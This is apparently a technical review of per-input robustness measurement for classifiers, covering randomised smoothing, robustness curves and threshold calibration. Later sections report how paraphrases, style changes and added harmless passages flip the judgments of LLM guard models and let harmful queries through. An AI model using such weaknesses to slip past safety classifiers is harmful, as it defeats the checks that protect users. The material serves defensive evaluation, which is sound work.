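A low flip rate is hard to measure. If the true rate is 1%, a test with 100 copies has a 37% chance of finding no change. If none of 10,000 copies changes class, the rate is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. At σ = 0.1, a flat boundary would then be at least 0.34 away. If a flat boundary is 0.5 away, it takes about 3.5 million copies on average to see one change. Doubling σ reduces this to about 160, but the estimate then requires the boundary to be flat over a wider region.

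Han and colleagues needed about 10,000 noisy copies per image for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits. Their two-class formula, Φ(d/σ) with the first-order distance as d, removes the need to count copies. With more classes, they use a multivariate normal distribution that takes the angles between the boundaries into account, because a copy can cross two boundaries at once and adding up the chances of crossing each one would count it twice.

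They also propose averaging the logit gaps and gradients over a few noisy copies before applying the formula. Five copies were enough. This version took three times as long as the plain formula on a graphics processor but was more accurate.

The averaging helps because high-dimensional noise vectors all have almost the same length. If a boundary curves equally in all directions, every noisy copy shifts the logit gap by about the same extra amount, and averaging a few copies captures it. For certain curved boundaries, Han and colleagues prove an error bound that depends on how far the largest curvature exceeds the average, whereas the bound for the plain formula depends on the largest curvature itself.

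Both formulas still depend on gradients. For the kinked classifier at σ = 0.2, five noisy copies have a 94% chance of all missing the kink, in which case the formula predicts almost no changes instead of 0.64%.

Stability under noise is partly visible in the images themselves. Han and colleagues trained a small network to tell images with high average-case robustness from those with low, and it was right 92% of the time on CIFAR-10. The same network was right only 58% of the time when the images were grouped by softmax confidence. The least stable images tended to have dull colours and objects that resembled their background. Stability also varied between classes, and images of frogs were more stable than images of airplanes.

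In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) use noise to assess a network on a whole data set. They estimate a value that the network's mean squared error will stay below with 95% probability, and plot it against the noise level. The curve resembles a maximum-bias curve, but with random noise instead of the worst contamination. Computing the curve requires the true labels, and it does not show which images are fragile.

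### Randomised smoothing

The flat-boundary formula is only an estimate for an ordinary classifier, but it becomes a guarantee for one built by randomised smoothing. The smoothed classifier assigns an image to the class that an existing classifier, the base classifier, gives most often to noisy copies of that image.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that no l2 change shorter than

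R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the smoothed prediction. Here p_A is the probability of the most common class among the noisy copies and p_B that of the runner-up. With two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula reduces to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is exactly the distance to a flat boundary.

The reason is that a flat boundary is the worst case. Suppose an adversary moves the image by δ. This shifts the cloud of noisy copies, making some points more likely and others less likely, and the change in likelihood depends only on a point's position along δ. Class A loses the most if it occupies the points that become least likely, which all lie on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Even then its share after the move is

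Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

The lower bound on the top class's probability at the shifted input stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The proof makes no assumption about the base classifier's gradients, so gradient masking cannot invalidate it. One cannot prove a larger radius from the class probabilities alone, because the decision boundary might be flat.

The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so an operator who computes R but keeps using the base classifier has no guarantee. In the narrow-corner example above, the base classifier changes its prediction at a distance of 0.233, even though R is 0.49. If the adversary moves the image to the tip of the corner, the smoothed classifier keeps its prediction because only one in 1,024 noisy copies falls inside the corner.

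The exact value of p_A is unknown, so it has to be estimated. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. A few noisy copies are used to identify the likely top class, then a larger, separate batch is used to compute a lower confidence limit for p_A, which replaces p_A in the formula. If the limit is not above one half, the classifier abstains. The table shows the largest radius that can be certified with a 0.1% risk of error when every copy in the batch agrees.

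| Noisy copies | Lower limit for p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.50σ |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 3.81σ |

According to Han and colleagues, the 2019 paper used 100,000 copies per image. Even with that many, certifying the usual l2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 requires a σ of at least 0.13. Covering every l-infinity change of 8/255 requires an l2 radius of 1.74, and therefore a σ of at least 0.46, nearly half the range of a pixel value. The base classifier has to recognise images through that noise, and an ordinary network often cannot.

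Niazi and colleagues measured the problem on a network that detects smiles in photographs of faces and had not been retrained for noise. They compared standard smoothing with their own method, manifold smoothing, which adds noise only in the directions that similar images differ. The table gives the share of 100 test images with a correct, certified prediction.

| σ | Standard smoothing | Manifold smoothing |
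|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 93% | 92% |
| 0.10 | 72% | 92% |
| 0.50 | 45% | 92% |
| 1.00 | 45% | 86% |

Manifold smoothing finds an image's 500 nearest neighbours in a data set and adds noise with the same pattern of variation as those neighbours. Its certified region is an ellipsoid that is longer in directions where the neighbours vary more. The aim is to certify robustness to natural variation, such as a slightly larger lesion in an X-ray, rather than to an adversary.

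The two columns therefore suit different tasks. With 500 neighbours, the ellipsoid covers at most 500 of the many thousands of directions in a photograph, and an adversary can use the rest. The noise is also weaker at the same σ, because manifold smoothing multiplies σ by the spread among the neighbours. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this makes the noise at most about half as long. The guarantee also requires the noise pattern to stay fixed when the image changes, but a system that looked up new neighbours for the altered image would use a different pattern.

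Researchers have also adapted smoothing to other norms, to fixed families of transformations, and to tasks such as object detection and image segmentation. Niazi and colleagues also cite a finding that choosing a separate noise level for each input can invalidate the guarantee unless the level changes slowly from one input to the next. Standard smoothing is a sound choice for flagging fragile inputs if it is acceptable to deploy the smoothed classifier and run the network hundreds or thousands of times per image.

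### A breakdown point for one prediction

Robustness quantification contaminates the classifier's learned probability distribution and leaves the input unchanged. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, developed it for generative classifiers, which learn a joint probability p(c, f) for every combination of a class c and a set of features f. The classifier predicts the class with the highest joint probability for the given features.

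The learned distribution p is never quite right, because the training data are limited or come from a different population. Detavernier and De Bock ask how wrong p could be before a given prediction changes. They use Huber's contamination model, which replaces p with (1 − ε)p + εp\*, where p\* may be any distribution. The score is the smallest ε for which some p\* changes the prediction or produces a tie. It is a breakdown point, with failure defined as a change of class instead of an infinite error.

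The worst contamination is easy to find. It puts all its probability on the runner-up class together with exactly the observed features. Let p₁ and p₂ be the joint probabilities of the predicted class and the runner-up. The two classes tie when

(1 − ε)p₁ = (1 − ε)p₂ + ε, which gives ε = (p₁ − p₂) / (1 + p₁ − p₂)

Since p₁ − p₂ is at most 1, the score can't exceed one half, which is also the upper limit for the breakdown point of the median.

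As a made-up example, a classifier decides between flu and a cold from a patient's main symptom. Half of the patients have flu and half have a cold. The main symptom is a cough in 60% of flu cases and 40% of colds, and chills in 2% of flu cases and 0.02% of colds. The classifier predicts flu for both symptoms.

| Main symptom | p₁ (flu) | p₂ (cold) | Probability of flu | Smallest ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
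| Cough | 0.30 | 0.20 | 60% | 9.1% |
| Chills | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 99% | 1.0% |

The more confident prediction is the less robust one. Only about 1% of patients have chills as their main symptom, so the prediction could change if the model leaves out a group of cold patients with chills that makes up 1% of the population. The gap p₁ − p₂ is the difference between the two class probabilities given the features, multiplied by the probability of the features, so the score is low for rare inputs as well as ambiguous ones. This could become a drawback with many features, because every exact combination is then rare and the score may reflect little besides that rarity.

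A second version suits naive Bayes classifiers, which multiply the probability of the class by a separate probability for each feature. It contaminates each of these distributions by the same fraction ε. In the example, it again gives 9.1% for a cough, but 1.9% for chills. Both scores are exact and take very little computation. If the true distribution is a contaminated version of p with a fraction below ε, the prediction stays the same. It may still be wrong for a particular patient, because patients with identical symptoms can have different illnesses.

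Detavernier and De Bock tested both scores on artificial data with three classes and four features. They trained naive Bayes classifiers on 25 to 100 examples, some of them from a shifted distribution, and checked whether accuracy rose when they kept only the most robust predictions. With more data and no shift, the scores were about as useful as five standard measures of uncertainty. As the training sets shrank or the shift grew, the uncertainty measures deteriorated much more than the robustness scores, which also varied less from one training set to another.

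The results on real data are more modest. In *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, Detavernier and De Bock (2026) extended the method to other kinds of contamination and to generative forests, which combine many decision trees into one joint distribution. On 11 data sets, they rejected the least trustworthy predictions and measured accuracy on the rest. For naive Bayes, the robustness and uncertainty scores differed little. For the forests, the table gives the average accuracy of the remaining predictions.

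| Score | 10% rejected | 90% rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness, three versions | 83.8–84.0% | 90.2–90.5% |
| Top probability | 83.8% | 81.4% |
| Best score from retrained forests | 84.1% | 91.7% |

Ranking predictions by top probability failed for the most confident ones, since accuracy fell when only the most confident tenth remained. The robustness scores avoided this drop without retraining. The scores in the last row need an ensemble of classifiers trained on resampled data, and a different score was best at each rejection rate. Detavernier and De Bock decline to name one as best overall.

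The method needs an explicit joint distribution, but an ordinary image network supplies only class probabilities for a given image. Detavernier and De Bock also distinguish their goal from resistance to an adversary who manipulates the features. In the example, a prediction of flu might tolerate 9% contamination and still change if someone altered the recorded symptom.

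## Larger distances, reworded text and inputs whose true label changes

The operator chooses the radius at which an input counts as fragile, but a local sensitivity score uses only derivatives at distance zero. As the radius grows, those derivatives describe less of the region within it. Text cannot be changed by very small amounts. A large enough change can also alter the true label, for example by turning a 3 into a 5, and a good classifier should then change its prediction.

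### Robustness curves that cross

A robustness curve gives the share of inputs that are still stable at each radius. In terms of the input margin d(x), it is

S(r) = the share of inputs with d(x) > r

Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) proposed such curves in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* to replace results at a single radius. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) use the true labels for the curves in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*. These curves plot the share of inputs for which some change within the radius gives a wrong prediction, so each curve starts at the ordinary error rate and rises.

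The curves of two classifiers can cross. Suppose every input has a margin of 0.03 under the first classifier, while under the second, half the inputs have a margin of 0.01 and half have 0.05. At a radius of 0.02, the first classifier is stable on all inputs and the second on half. At 0.04, the first is stable on none and the second still on half. Risse and colleagues prove that two curves can cross any number of times. For any two finite lists of radii with no radius in common, there are two classifiers and a data distribution for which one classifier's curve is higher at every radius in one list and lower at every radius in the other.

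They found crossings in small CIFAR-10 networks too. The table gives the error rate under l-infinity attacks.

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Robust loss | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| Margin penalty with adversarial training | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| Margin penalty for several norms | 54% | 74% | 91% |

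Adversarial training gives the lowest error at 1/255, but at 8/255 it has the highest error of the four robust methods. Comparing these networks only at a very small radius would therefore lead to a bad choice for a larger one. Part of the difference at 1/255 may come from images that the networks misclassify even without an attack, since the error rates include them.

Despite this, 12 of the 22 conference papers on adversarial robustness that Risse and colleagues checked reported results for only one radius. Training for one radius may also distort the curve. On two datasets of small greyscale images, the curve bent close to the training radius, possibly because training had moved the boundary only just past it.

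Curves of sensitivity against attack radius do not always cross. *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) measured how far an attack could shift a network's prediction of a brain response. Standard networks were already very sensitive at the smallest radius tested, while adversarially trained ones needed larger changes, so a small radius was enough to separate the two groups.

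### How far the gradient norm predicts damage

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, by Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), is an early test of whether the gradient predicts adversarial vulnerability. They trained CIFAR-10 networks of one architecture with several kinds and strengths of regularisation. For each network, they compared the average norm of the loss gradient with the share of images whose predicted class PGD could change. The networks fell almost on a single curve, whatever the training method. Other attacks, including DeepFool, raised or lowered the curve but didn't change its general shape.

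They also explain why large images are a problem. Consider one output connected to d pixel values by random weights. Networks usually start training with weights of typical size 1/√d, which keeps the output at a reasonable scale. An adversary who shifts every pixel value by ε in the harmful direction then moves the output by about

ε · d · (1/√d) = ε√d

Enlarging a CIFAR-10 image from 32 to 256 pixels on each side multiplies the input dimension d by 64, so this effect should grow eightfold. In trained networks, the average gradient norm did grow roughly in proportion to √d, although adversarial training weakened the trend. A gradient-norm threshold chosen for one image size may therefore be far too high or too low for another.

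But the attacks were very weak. They shifted pixel values by at most 0.5% of their range (about a sixth of 8/255) in the comparison of training methods, and by at most 0.08% (about a fortieth of 8/255) in the tests of image size. Even at 0.08%, the gradients at the enlarged images were on average only half as large as those at nearby points, so a first-order prediction would have missed about half the increase in loss.

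The comparison also concerns whole networks, so it doesn't show whether the gradient identifies the fragile images. When Ngnawé and colleagues ranked single images by logit margin, the AUROC stayed high at several radii, but the logit margin is computed without a gradient.

### When the prediction should change

Let d\*(x) be the length of the smallest change after which people would put the input in a different class. If d(x) is smaller than d\*(x), the classifier can change its prediction when people would still give the input the same label. If d(x) is larger, the classifier may keep its prediction after the true label has changed, which is called excessive invariance. A label-free score can estimate d(x), but d\*(x) depends on human judgement. An input with excessive invariance gets a good score because its prediction is stable.

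Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, altered handwritten digits to try to change their true label. Their program took a digit, searched for the closest digit of another class after small rotations and shifts, and moved the original towards it within an l-infinity limit. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then classified a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. The table gives the share of altered digits to which at least 70% of the people gave the same new label.

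| Limit on each pixel change | Made by program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Next, they gave neural networks the altered digits that people now labeled differently. At a limit of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with the new human label on 33% of them, while one trained to resist attacks of exactly this size agreed on none. These rates come from a few dozen images at most, but across networks trained for a range of radii, those trained for larger radii also agreed with the new labels less often.

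The most telling results come from a network proven to classify 87% of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits altered by the program, it kept the original label 96% of the time, as the proof would suggest, but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. These figures match the shares of digits whose label had not changed for people, so the network missed almost all of the real label changes. A perfect detector of fragile inputs would have classified nearly all of these digits as stable.

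Distances between inputs in a data set are a poor guide to where this problem starts. In Risse and colleagues' sample of handwritten digits, the two closest digits of different classes were 0.88 apart in the l-infinity norm, and they concluded that robustness at 0.3 was a reasonable goal. But at 0.3, people already labelled some digits differently. A data set contains mostly clear digits and few ambiguous ones between classes, so a network isn't penalised for being stable over too large a radius.

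The same distances do give an upper limit on the radius. If two images of different classes are a distance D apart, the image halfway between them can have only one predicted class, so no classifier can be both right and stable on both images at radius D/2. Risse and colleagues place the start of this conflict at D, twice the radius at which it begins. For CIFAR-10, D is 0.27 and the limit is about 34/255. For a collection of German traffic signs, D is 0.07 and the limit is about 9/255, barely above the usual 8/255.

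On CIFAR-10, people may label an image differently before changes reach the 34/255 limit. Tramèr and colleagues cite a finding that changes of 25/255 can reliably mislead people. Excessive invariance is probably a minor problem at the usual radius of 8/255, which is well below that, but some defences have aimed for 32/255.

A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building an ideal one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. An ideal measure would place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. One could then classify any image correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled example.

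### Different images with identical logits

Excessive invariance becomes extreme when there is no limit on distance. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built a network that can run backwards. It turns an image into its logits and many other numbers that don't affect the classification. They combined the logits of one image with the other numbers from a second image, then ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the logits of the first.

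This worked on ImageNet, where all 1,000 logits stayed the same and the network was about as accurate as a standard ResNet18. A gradient search produced nearly the same effect in an ordinary ResNet152. The logit margin, the top probability and FI for the whole image depend only on the logits, so they can't distinguish between two images with the same logits. A gradient might differ, but it wouldn't necessarily be larger for the misclassified image.

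In another experiment, Jacobsen and colleagues added one pixel to each handwritten digit in the training set, whose position revealed the class. An ordinary network made no errors on these images. Without the extra pixel, its error rate was 73.8%, although the digits looked almost the same. It had learned to rely on the pixel and largely ignore the digit, so it was too sensitive to the pixel and not sensitive enough to the rest of the image. Their training method, which discourages a network from leaving useful information out of its logits, reduced the error of a reversible network from 57.1% to 34.7%.

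### Rewording a text

A sentence cannot be changed by a distance of 0.001, because the smallest possible edit changes a character or a word, and adding "not" can reverse the meaning. Language models convert each word or word fragment into a list of numbers called an embedding, and Dai and colleagues computed gradients with respect to those numbers. But a point near an embedding usually does not correspond to any word, so a small gradient is weak evidence about what a real rewording would do. Researchers therefore reword the text and count how often the prediction changes, much as they do with noisy copies of an image.

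*Guarding the Meaning*, by Pinneri and Louizos (2025), applies this test to guard models, which classify another language model's output as safe or unsafe. One guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, which counts as unsafe.

For the main test, a language model wrote responses and paraphrases of them, then removed paraphrases it judged to have a different meaning. A response counts as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases scores on the other side of 0.5 from the original. The table groups responses by original score: 0.25 or below (confidently unsafe), 0.75 or above (confidently safe), and in between.

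| Guard model | Unsafe | In between | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard v3 8B | 50% | 83% | 0.25% |
| LLaMA Guard v3 1B | 75% | 77% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian v3.1 8B | 60% | 24% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian v3.1 2B | 36% | 49% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 39% | 50% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53% | 51% | 0.49% |

Judgments in the two outer columns are equally far from the threshold, so a score based on confidence does not distinguish between them. For LLaMA Guard v3 8B, however, the "unsafe" judgments flipped 200 times as often as the "safe" ones. For two of the models, confident "unsafe" judgments flipped more often than uncertain ones. Anyone using confidence to find fragile judgments therefore needs to look at each predicted class separately.

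The exact flip rates for "unsafe" judgments are uncertain. Round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that few responses were judged unsafe. Counting a flip when any paraphrase succeeds also raises the rate. If each of ten independent paraphrases had a 7% chance of flipping a judgment, the rate would reach about 50%. The test uses no true labels, so some flips may have corrected false alarms.

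Confident "safe" judgments also flipped more often when the style changed more. When Pinneri and Louizos had responses rewritten as legal prose, Shakespearean English or pirate talk, the flip rate for these judgments rose to 6.5% for LLaMA Guard v3 8B and 18.9% for Granite Guardian v3.1 8B. Training the models to give paraphrases similar scores reduced flips on ordinary paraphrases, but it raised these two rates in the new styles to 10.0% and 26.9%.

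Training a model to score paraphrases alike can also make it too invariant. When Pinneri and Louizos trained each model towards the average score of a set of paraphrases, few judgments flipped, but accuracy fell slightly. The models had drifted towards calling everything safe, which reduces flips because a model that always gives the same answer never changes its judgment. A more cautious target, usually below the middle of the scores, avoided the loss of accuracy on average.

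When the true labels are known, one can look for fragile answers among the correct ones. *FragileFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for multiple-choice questions, adding typing errors, distracting text or new formatting to each question. A correct answer counts as fragile if the right option leads by less than a set margin. This can guide training, but the right option is unknown when the model is in use.

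### Adding harmless documents

Many systems look up documents and add them to a user's question before a language model answers it. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such documents change the judgments of five guard models. The study added five harmless Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful queries. The passages left each query as harmful as before, so the judgments should have stayed the same.

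On average, 10.9% of the judgments about queries changed, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. Since every query was harmful, each change from right to wrong let a harmful query through. Llama Guard 4 did worst, changing 24% of its judgments, about 90% of them for the worse, so the passages caused it to miss roughly 22 of every 100 harmful queries. When the models judged responses instead of queries, 8.4% of judgments changed, and in a sample of 150 that She and colleagues checked by hand, 64% of the changes were for the worse.

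Adding passages after the first made little difference. One passage changed 12.4% of GPT-oss-20B's judgments about responses, and eight changed 15.5%. Linear extrapolation from the first result would predict 99% for eight, so it isn't useful here.

The flip rate needs no labels and takes only one more run of the guard model per input, but it measures the effect of one particular change. Llama Guard 4 had the highest flip rate of the five guard models on queries but the lowest of the three Llama Guards on responses, so a model with a low flip rate in one role may have a high one in another.

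### When every embedding drifts

Some safety classifiers take a language model's embeddings as input instead of the text. If a developer updates the language model but keeps the old classifier, all the embeddings may shift at once. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They computed one embedding, scaled to length 1, for each of 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic. They trained a linear classifier on 70% of the comments. Then, without changing the classifier, they added random noise to the test embeddings and rescaled them.

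Without noise, the classifier's AUROC for separating toxic comments from harmless ones was 85–90%. Noise with a standard deviation σ of up to 0.01 lowered it by less than 5%. At σ = 0.028, it was 49.75%, no better than guessing, and it stayed near 50% with more noise.

The classifier failed after a large change: noise with σ = 0.02 typically turns the embedding by about 31 degrees. Sahoo and colleagues describe this noise as a change of 2%, or about one degree, but their formula applies σ to each of the embedding's 896 numbers. The total noise therefore has a typical length of 0.02 × √896, or about 0.6.

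The sharpness of the drop is also hard to explain. If the toxicity scores within each class are roughly normal, a loss of five percentage points at σ = 0.01 should leave an AUROC of about 70% at σ = 0.028. The study reports a similar collapse after adding the same vector to every embedding. Apart from the rescaling, this shifts every score of a linear classifier by the same amount, so the ranking should hardly change. The exact threshold deserves little weight until someone reproduces the drop with real model updates, which the study did not test.

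Accuracy fell to 51.7%, but average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, and 72% of the errors had a confidence above 80%. Noise can push a comment's score well past zero, so a wrong prediction can have as high a confidence as a right one.

Curvature played no part in the failure of this linear classifier. An operator could compute every comment's exact distance to the boundary and still get no warning, because that distance depends only on where the shifted embedding lies, not on whether it still represents the comment the way the classifier learned.

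Drift moves all inputs, mostly in directions that barely affect their distance from the boundary, while an adversary picks one input and the direction that most affects its classification. An adversary who could edit these embeddings directly would need a change only about a thirtieth as long as random noise with the same typical effect. The input margin measures vulnerability to such targeted changes, but it may rank inputs wrongly for random ones. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) gives an example of two inputs at very different distances from the boundary that are equally robust to natural variation.

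Drift is easier to catch because it affects many inputs at once. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining the classifier after every model update and checking it on newly labelled comments. Even without labels, an operator can run the same comments through the old and new versions and count how many decisions change. An attack on a single comment would not show up in that count.

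## Calibrating a score for a classifier in use

The right threshold for a score differs between classifiers, as Ngnawé and colleagues found for the logit margin. Operators therefore have to find a threshold for their own classifier by attacking a sample of its inputs and comparing the results with the inputs' scores. The attacks take computation but need no labels.

### Choosing a norm and a radius

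The norm and radius should describe changes that could happen to an input. Someone who can edit an image file can shift every pixel value slightly, which suits an l-infinity limit. A sticker or a speck of dirt changes a few pixels a lot, so a limit on the number of changed pixels fits better. If the only threat is sensor noise, nobody is choosing the worst direction, so the flip rate under realistic noise matters more than the input margin. Whatever the norm, the radius should stay below the distance at which people would label the input differently.

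Verification programs try to prove that inputs are stable. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on a network that predicts how long an aircraft part will last. The test changes 2 to 16 of the network's inputs, such as sensor readings, by 5–40%. Another test moves a robot's camera by about a hundredth of a millimetre. A change this small suits current verification programs, but a robot's camera moves much further in practice.

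### Measuring input margins on recent inputs

Next, the operator draws a random sample of recent inputs and runs several attacks on each one to look for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. The smallest such change found across the attacks is an upper limit on the input margin.

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, checked how close such limits are to the true distances. They ran six attacks and random noise on about 2,300 handwritten digits and 2,300 CIFAR-10 images, then used an exact solver to find the true distances. The smallest change found by any of these methods was on average 2–5% larger than the true distance, and the two were almost perfectly correlated. Three well-chosen attacks did nearly as well as the full set. A faster version of the attacks was about as accurate and took 8 hours on a desktop computer for all 18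 networks.

An error this regular is easy to correct. If the attacks overestimate margins by 4%, the operator can count an image as fragile at 8/255 when its estimated margin is at most 8.3/255. But the exact solver could handle only networks with up to about 80,000 parameters, and those trained on CIFAR-10 classified at most 56% of images correctly. Nobody knows the true distances for large networks, where the error may be bigger.

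*AttackBench* (2024) helps an operator choose attacks by ranking them on a single measure of effectiveness and computation. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) explains that each attack gets a score for every model as well as an average, so the operator can look for an attack that does well on networks similar to the one in use.

### Setting the threshold

Each sampled input now has a score and an estimated input margin. The operator computes the Kendall correlation between the two, the AUROC at the chosen radius, and the false-positive rate (the share of stable inputs flagged) at 95% detection. For a score such as the logit margin, where low values suggest fragility, the threshold is the lowest value that flags 95% of the fragile inputs in the sample.

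The precision of this threshold depends on the number of fragile inputs in the sample, not on the sample size. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked 500 images. If 30% of them are fragile, 150 images determine the threshold, and the true detection rate probably lies between 91% and 99%. If only 1% are fragile, the sample contains about five fragile images, far too few to set the threshold precisely. Finding 150 at that rate would require attacking about 15,000 inputs.

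The fragile inputs that the score misses are also worth examining. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that average accuracy under attack gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack, and the same is true of an AUROC. Missing an input with a margin of 1/255 is worse than missing one with a margin of 7.9/255, although each counts as one miss.

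### How many flags are right?

The share of flags that are correct depends on how common fragile inputs are. The table shows what happens to 10,000 inputs at 95% detection and a false-positive rate of 17.6%, as for one of the CIFAR-10 networks Ngnawé and colleagues tested.

| Share of inputs that are fragile | Fragile inputs flagged | Stable inputs flagged | All flags | Flags that are right | Fragile inputs missed |
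|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,850 | 1,232 | 4,082 | 70% | 150 |
| 10% | 950 | 1,584 | 2,534 | 37% | 50 |
| 1% | 95 | 1,742 | 1,837 | 5% | 5 |

The first row is realistic for that network, which classifies 92.4% of images correctly without an attack and 67.3% under attack. So about 25% of its predictions are correct but fragile, and most of its wrong predictions are probably fragile too.

In the last row, 19 of every 20 flags are false alarms, although the score is as good as before. For half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall below 1%, but the lowest rate Ngnawé and colleagues measured at 95% detection was about 6%. But many of the false alarms are probably near misses, with input margins just above the radius.

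The table holds both error rates fixed to isolate the effect of the base rate. In practice a smaller radius would change all three numbers, so the operator has to measure them again for each radius.

### Recalibrating after an update or a shift

Retraining can change robustness greatly while accuracy barely changes. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on handwritten digits that differed only in the random seed. Their accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. On average, a verification program could prove that 54.3% of 100 test images were stable at a radius of 0.007, but the standard deviation across networks was 28.9 points. Some of this spread may come from differences in how easy the networks are to verify, because the program had only five minutes per image. Even so, an operator can't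 assume that a threshold set before retraining still works just because accuracy hasn't changed.

Le and Cao also split the test images into halves. On digits, the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with a correlation of at least 0.97. When the networks searched photographs of Mars for frost, the correlation was as low as 0.31. Chance explains some of this weaker correlation, since each half had 50 images, but the result is still a reason to calibrate on more than one sample.

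The inputs can also change. Ngnawé and colleagues tested the logit margin only on images like the training data. An operator can detect a change without labels by monitoring the scores. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) applies this method to four classifiers that detect harmful prompts. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference set. For every possible score, it computes the share of each set at or below that score, and it raises an alarm if the largest difference between the two shares exceeds a threshold.

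In 86.8% of 800 runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the inputs changed and raised none on a matching stream without a change. With a window of 100 scores, it took about 40 inputs to react. But most of the runs switched from harmless prompts to harmful ones, so they show that the monitor can detect a change in the mix of inputs without showing that it can detect falling accuracy. On varied traffic, false alarms were 5.4 times as frequent until Leong recalibrated the monitor on similar traffic.

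The same monitor could track a fragility score and signal when to repeat the attacks. It would not detect a change in the relation between score and input margin if the scores still looked the same, so the operator would still need to attack a small fresh sample from time to time.

A missing score should count as a flag. Leong also used reasoning models as monitors and limited each answer to 16 tokens (short pieces of text). Three of these models returned no valid score in 100 attempts because they used up the limit before answering, and the software recorded a default score instead.

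### Checks for a misleading score

Calibration can miss errors caused by gradient masking, because most attacks that search for the smallest change use gradients, as many scores do. If masking hides nearby failures, the attacks overestimate the input margins and the score makes the inputs look robust, so the two may agree well although both are wrong. The operator should therefore make three comparisons on the sample before relying on a threshold.

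| Comparison | Result | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| One-step and many-step attacks at the same radius | Similar success | The slope at the input is a fair guide at this radius |
| | Many steps succeed far more often | The slope changes within the radius, so local scores need caution |
| | One step succeeds more often | The many-step attack is failing |
| Gradient-based and gradient-free attacks | Gradient-free attacks find smaller changes | The gradients are misleading |
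| | Gradient-free attacks do no better | No sign of masking, if those attacks are strong |
| Straight-line prediction and measured margin loss at several radii | Close agreement | Dividing margin by slope should work up to the largest radius tested |
| | Measured loss is larger | The straight line misses fragile inputs |
| | Measured loss is smaller | The straight line gives false alarms, or the attack is failing |
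| | Measured loss falls as the radius grows | The attack is failing |

The one-step comparison exposes catastrophic overfitting immediately, since an overfitted network withstands one-step attacks but not PGD.

A gradient-free attack has less information than a gradient-based one, so it should not succeed more often. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports success rates of 18.7–31.5% for gradient-free attacks and 31.2–37.2% for gradient-based ones, and concludes that its defence doesn't mask gradients. The numbers are consistent with that conclusion, but weak gradient-free attacks could produce similar numbers even if the defence did mask gradients.

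AutoAttack combines both kinds. *Auto-ART* reports that the original AutoAttack study re-tested more than 50 defences and measured a lower accuracy than before in all but one case, often by more than 10 points. A newer attack has since beaten AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences, so surviving AutoAttack doesn't prove that a network is robust either. Nor does a training method's good record guarantee that a particular network trained with it is robust. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that a well-known form of adversarial training sometimes produces networks with a much higher accuracy under PGD than under AutoAttack, and that this is more likely with small batches, high learning rates and many classes.

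For the straight-line comparison, the operator multiplies the slope by each radius and checks the result against the largest loss of margin an attack achieves at that radius. On the smooth step, the two agree closely at a distance of 0.3 but not at 0.5, so the tests must extend at least to the radius the operator cares about. The choice of direction also matters, and *DRIFT* compared slopes along ten random directions per image, which would mostly miss the one an adversary would choose.

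The true margin loss never shrinks as the radius grows, so if the measured loss shrinks, the attack has missed a more damaging perturbation. For example, *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports that an attack's results on one of its ballot-mark classifiers did not change steadily with the radius.

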